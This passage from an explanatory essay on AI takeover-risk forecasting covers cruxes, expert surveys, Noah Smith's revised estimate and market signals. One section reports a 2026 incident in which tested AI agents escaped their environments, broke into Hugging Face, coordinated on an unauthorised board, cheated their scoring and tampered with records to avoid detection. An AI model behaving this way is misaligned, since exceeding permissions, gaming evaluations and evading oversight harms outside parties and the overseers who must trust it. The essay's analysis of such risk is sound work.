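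Comparing estimates in percentage points can also hide how much someone has changed their mind. The sceptics gave METR's finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Suppose it would raise a worried forecaster's estimate from 20% to 30%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 29, even though the sceptics' estimate had risen tenfold. But the ratio between the two estimates would fall from 200 to 30.

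The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by real systems. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many ordinary abilities are popular subjects of debate, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

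One of the most informative questions was whether a participant's peers would change their minds. It makes sense to take notice when someone with good judgement changes their mind, but when several colleagues do so after reading the same report, their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

The researchers did not know how the cruxes were related, so they couldn't say what people should believe if several happened together. The institute's *conditional trees* are better suited to this. In a conditional tree, experts forecast one event, then forecast a second event separately for each outcome of the first. In the invented tree below, there is a 20% chance of a finding of dangerous autonomy by 2030. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that governments agree on strict controls.

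| Path | Chance of the path | Chance of catastrophe on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous autonomy found, strict controls follow | 10% | 8% |
| Dangerous autonomy found, no strict controls | 10% | 20% |
| No dangerous autonomy found | 80% | 1.5% |

The overall risk is 0.8% + 2% + 1.2%, or 4%. A finding of dangerous autonomy would raise it to 14%, and strict controls would then lower it to 8%. A forecaster who treated the two events separately might miss that the controls matter most after the finding. The method's weakness is that a tree with just ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 paths, too many for anyone to judge each one carefully.

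### Have the sceptics read the arguments?

Perhaps the two sides disagree because one is unfamiliar with the other's arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he invited. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that its users can control and those who saw it as an agent that users might not be able to control.

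Experts who knew the safety literature were more likely to see AI as an agent. Field asked about *scalable oversight*, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

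His data could have other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The links are also modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. And 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so many experts evidently accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

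The institute's project is stronger evidence against Field's explanation. Its sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and could summarise their opponents' arguments well, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

Field also tested whether reading would change opinions. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people completed enough to be included in this test, or about 22 per text, so it could have missed a small effect.

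An audience at Harvard gave higher estimates of AI risk, on average, after a public event in March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a moderated conversation in which he faced objections, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

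Newcomers' estimates changed most after the talk. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The talk may have given newcomers arguments that experts had already taken into account, or newcomers may be easier to persuade of anything.

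The audience had chosen to hear about Soares's book, and Soares was one of the study's two authors. No comparison group heard an equally good speaker argue the other side. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly different estimates from those who knew less, which fits poorly with Field's suggestion. The study is good evidence that an hour with Soares makes people more worried, but it doesn't help much in judging how worried they should be.

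### One update in numbers

It is easier to say how far an observation should move an estimate when the forecaster has already written down what she would believe afterwards. The median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress to 2030 and at 2% after slow progress. A forecaster who accepts both figures, thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and ignores anything in between should put the overall risk at

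0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If progress turns out to be rapid, her estimate goes to 10%. Her odds go from 1 to 24 to 1 to 9, so the news has a likelihood ratio of 24/9, or about 2.7. She can get the same number from the definition. Of her 4% risk, 2.5 points come from rapid progress, so rapid progress precedes 62.5% of the catastrophes she can imagine. It precedes only about 23% of the futures without one:

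0.625 / 0.234 ≈ 2.7

If progress is slow instead, she falls to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.5.

Her colleague accepts the same two figures but thinks rapid progress has a 75% chance, so he starts at 8%. The same news also raises his estimate to 10%, but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 because his starting estimate already reflected most of the bad news. People who have long expected rapid progress should therefore be fairly calm when it arrives, though this may look like complacency to someone who has just been surprised.

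Both forecasters are estimating the chance of mass deaths involving AI, not of a takeover.

### How Noah Smith got from 1% to 10%

The economist Noah Smith is one of the few well-known commentators who have announced a large change of mind. He explained it in early 2026 to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith had previously put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%, and said he might have given 1% for the collapse of civilisation. He now put the chance of extinction or collapse at about 10%.

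Smith's estimate of the danger from a superintelligent machine with its own aims had hardly changed. He was more worried about what he called a genie, an extremely capable system that does what a person tells it, even if that person wants to start a plague. His 10% is not his estimate of the chance of a takeover, because most of it depends on a human giving the order.

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith says that in 2023 he thought language models could only talk. He didn't foresee that they would write and run software with little human help, and he admits he probably should have, because code is also a kind of language. He still thinks a robot uprising is a long way off, because AI needs people to act for it in the physical world.

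Going from 1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning it is eleven times as likely in a world heading for collapse as in one that isn't. Good coding agents seem unlikely to meet that standard. But Smith was also correcting his earlier estimate, which covered only one route to disaster, after noticing another. Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" in such a case, instead of trying to make the new figure consistent with the old one.

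Smith also admitted to less respectable influences. He says he began one gloomy post in a bad mood because his rabbit was sick. He also asked several AI models for estimates and argued with them until their answers rose from about 1.5% to 10%. Because he pressed for a higher figure, their final answers are not independent support for 10%, but he also looked at surveys of researchers and saw many answers near that number.

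### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic's agents also escaped their test environments and entered outside companies' systems during security tests, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

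METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents were trying to get a better score on their test. About 1,200 of them, in supposedly separate environments, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, agents had worked out a general way to cheat. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with records.

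METR rates such incidents on two scales, explained in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly goes beyond what its user allowed, and *deceptiveness* is what it does to avoid detection. The July agents exceeded what their users allowed and acted to avoid detection. Neither scale measures whether an agent has goals that would outlast its task, which is the most important question for a takeover.

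The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI systems have no stake in their own continuation, however complex their tasks become. He distinguishes the short-sighted objectives that people give a machine from the goals of evolved animals, which include staying alive and resisting interference. Breakthrough Journal likewise sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without it.

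Instrumental convergence doesn't require volition in that sense, and agents that break into another company to improve a test score are a fair example of it. But the example supports only part of the theory, because an agent whose goal ends with the test has little reason to seek lasting control. Breaking into a company is also far easier than governing the world.

The table shows how a forecaster might use this to update her estimate. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the facts in the rows above it.

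| What people learned | Chance if a takeover is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke rules to score better on a test | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Many separate agents cooperated to do it | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| They wanted a score, not money, computing power or survival | 60% | 95% | 0.6 |

The three ratios multiply to about 1.9. If she gave a takeover a 4% chance before July, she should now give it about 7%. The agents pursued only a score, which lowers her estimate, though headlines about the attack would probably focus on the cooperation.

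The result depends heavily on the second row. A sceptic might say that cooperation was always likely, because the agents had similar training and the same task. If he gives it a 35% chance in a world heading for takeover and a 30% chance otherwise, the three ratios multiply to about 0.8, and his estimate should fall from 4% to 3.3%, while another reasonable reader of the same report could raise theirs.

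Further investigation could narrow that disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The incident is weak evidence about later systems if the cause was a flaw in one training run that the developers can reliably remove, but much stronger evidence if agents from different companies behave this way after very different training.

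In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the case "an absolutely wild incident". Surprise is a reason to reconsider, especially for someone who studies such systems for a living, but it doesn't by itself favour one side. She would need to ask whether people who expect a takeover found the event less surprising than people who don't.

The case also falls short of the crux from 2023, which required an AI to copy itself, gather resources and survive an attempt to shut it down. Breaking into a company's computers does not meet that standard. A sceptic who promised to become ten times as worried after such a finding does not have to do so yet, but she should probably consider the finding more likely than the 1% her group gave it.

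### Could visible failures make people safer?

An incident can also reduce the danger by prompting people to act. A small kitchen fire may leave a family safer if it leads them to repair bad wiring. Smith told Shapira that incidents of rogue AI lower his p(doom), and that he expects society to respond after some growing pains.

The forecaster who went from 4% to about 7% can work out what this would take. If the response to the July attack removes a fraction *c* of the remaining risk, her estimate becomes

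7.3% × (1 − *c*)

which is below 4% only if *c* is more than about 45%. The attack would therefore have to lead to changes that remove nearly half of the danger. If she expects them to remove a fifth, she ends at 5.8%, higher than where she began.

The attack has so far drawn a larger response than earlier warnings did. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers called the attack a "warning shot" and asked AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response. In September Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, partly because of the attack. Smith, writing on Noahpinion, thinks AI executives' fear is sincere because they called for a slowdown against their own financial interests.

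Forecasters should lower their estimates of a takeover in proportion to how likely reforms are to happen and work. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that the prospect of federal AI safety legislation before the November election may be "remote". The largest companies promised at the White House to police themselves, while China rejected Amodei's call to slow down. None of this has yet measurably reduced the risk.

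*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how one attack can give the same person reasons for both more and less worry. Its author used to think extinction unlikely, partly because politicians and the public would eventually crack down on AI companies. The author still expects a crackdown and thinks the attack may be the jolt society needs, but complains that society is mostly not waking up.

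Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone should count on an AI failure to serve as a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people get used to each failure, so when an AI makes a slightly more serious escape attempt the next day, it isn't news. The page adds that clear disasters probably won't involve superintelligence, because a machine able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that people could survive and learn from.

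The first claim can be tested, and the public reaction since July counts against it so far. People paid much more attention to Coxon's resignation than to similar ones in earlier years. The second claim is a better objection to Smith, because lessons from today's agents may not carry over to a machine that behaves well until it is sure of winning. Early failures are reassuring only if companies fix the causes instead of teaching agents to avoid getting caught.

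### What both camps would accept

After the July attack, Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that people used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power and "magically" scale it up. He writes that companies then did both by ordinary means. People can easily say after the fact that an old objection was never the important one. They can guard against this by agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their estimates.

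*AI 2027* argues that AI could transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, like electricity. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agreed on.

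Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest test is *strong AGI*, by which they mean AI systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy such systems within the next decade. Slower progress to strong AGI would not refute their view. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems do the research that produces their successors.

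High benchmark scores would do little to show whether *AI 2027* or its rivals are right. Both camps thought that a single AI system might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so the likelihood ratio of that result is close to 1. Some basic failures would be similarly weak evidence, since none of the five would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

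Both camps also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will keep misbehaving in ways that tests often miss, so an agent that breaks rules is consistent with both views. But both had also written that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI. The scale of the July attack, in which agents ran a joint project for several days without permission, is some evidence against that claim, depending on what counts as long.

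Another shared forecast may already be too cautious. The five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but Smith and Alexander say an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics needs no laboratory and that people chose the problem. Still, if the claim is true, both camps have reason to expect faster progress than they did before, even though it doesn't show which of them is right about control.

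Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had previously moved their forecasts for strong AGI later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The forecasters attributed the changes to both events and improvements to their model. Revising in both directions is a good sign, since a forecaster whose estimate only ever rises has probably been ignoring evidence she could have used earlier.

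The five agree that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. They want companies to disclose capability trends, safety incidents and test results, and they are working on measurements that could show which of the two futures they describe is coming before it arrives. Without that disclosure, only the companies would see this evidence, and outsiders couldn't use it to update their estimates.

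### Interest rates and share prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong about the future, so market prices might contain better information than surveys. The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who predict doom why they don't bet on falling share prices. The podcast host responds to this challenge in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* and concedes that Cowen has a point about interest rates.

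The point follows from a simple economic model. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. If people value each 1% rise in income equally, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

interest rate = impatience + expected growth in incomes + yearly chance of extinction

With impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a Singularity, the rate would be about 21%. Interest rates near normal are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic Singularity soon.

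Interest rates tell us much less about extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over the next decade is about 1.05% a year, which would raise the rate from 3% to about 4%, but more government borrowing could have the same effect. If the 10% covers the whole period to 2100, it comes to about 0.14% a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond prices. Hinton's estimate should have a slight effect on interest rates, and the median in the AI Impacts survey might have none.

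Share prices are even harder to interpret. If a company's profits grow by 3% a year, an investor who wants a 7% return would value it at 25 times its yearly payout, because 1/(0.07 − 0.03) is 25. A 1.05% chance each year of losing everything reduces that to about 20. But if AI also adds one percentage point to growth, the price returns to about 25. Shapira, who takes the danger very seriously, calculated a price of 20 times earnings on his own assumptions, so a high p(doom) seems compatible with paying a good price for shares.

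Shorting the market is also not a sensible bet on extinction. A short seller would collect nothing if everyone died, and could go bankrupt before then if AI companies did well for ten years. Prices would react more clearly to a takeover that threatened property rights without killing anyone, provided investors foresaw it. To do so, they would need to understand the technology better than the researchers do, and few have reason to spend much time on an event that would make their winnings worthless.

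### Observations to watch for

The table shows which way each observation should move the estimate of someone with no firm view of how likely a takeover is. In several rows, people disagree about whether the observation reveals a system's goals or only behavior that could conceal them.

| Observation | Effect on the estimated chance of a takeover | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find an AI system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Up, most of all for sceptics | People who, like Boudry, think the system would have no stake in surviving |
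| Far more capable systems arrive by 2030 and testers find nothing of the kind | Down | Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a capable machine to hide its intentions |
| Agents seize resources or resist shutdown when it doesn't help their task | Up sharply | People who think the agents are imitating stories about rogue AI |
| Developers trace misbehaviour to its cause in training, and it stops in later models | Down | People who suspect that the models have learned to hide it |
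| A break-in like July's happens again after companies promised to prevent it | Up, because correction has failed | People who regard each visible failure as a useful lesson |
| Companies deploy strong AGI before 2035 | Up | Smith, who expects very advanced AI to prefer peaceful coexistence |
| Robots can run power stations and data centres without people | Up, and more so for extinction | People who expect owners to keep reliable control of the robots |
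| The United States and China agree on limits to AI development and enforce them | Down | Narayanan and Kapoor, who think restrictions would probably increase the risk |
| AI outscores experts on all of today's benchmarks | Hardly any | Enthusiasts who treat the scores as proof of general ability |
| Long-term interest rates jump with no change in inflation or government borrowing | Slightly up, but much more for a Singularity | Economists who suspect an ordinary cause that nobody has found yet |
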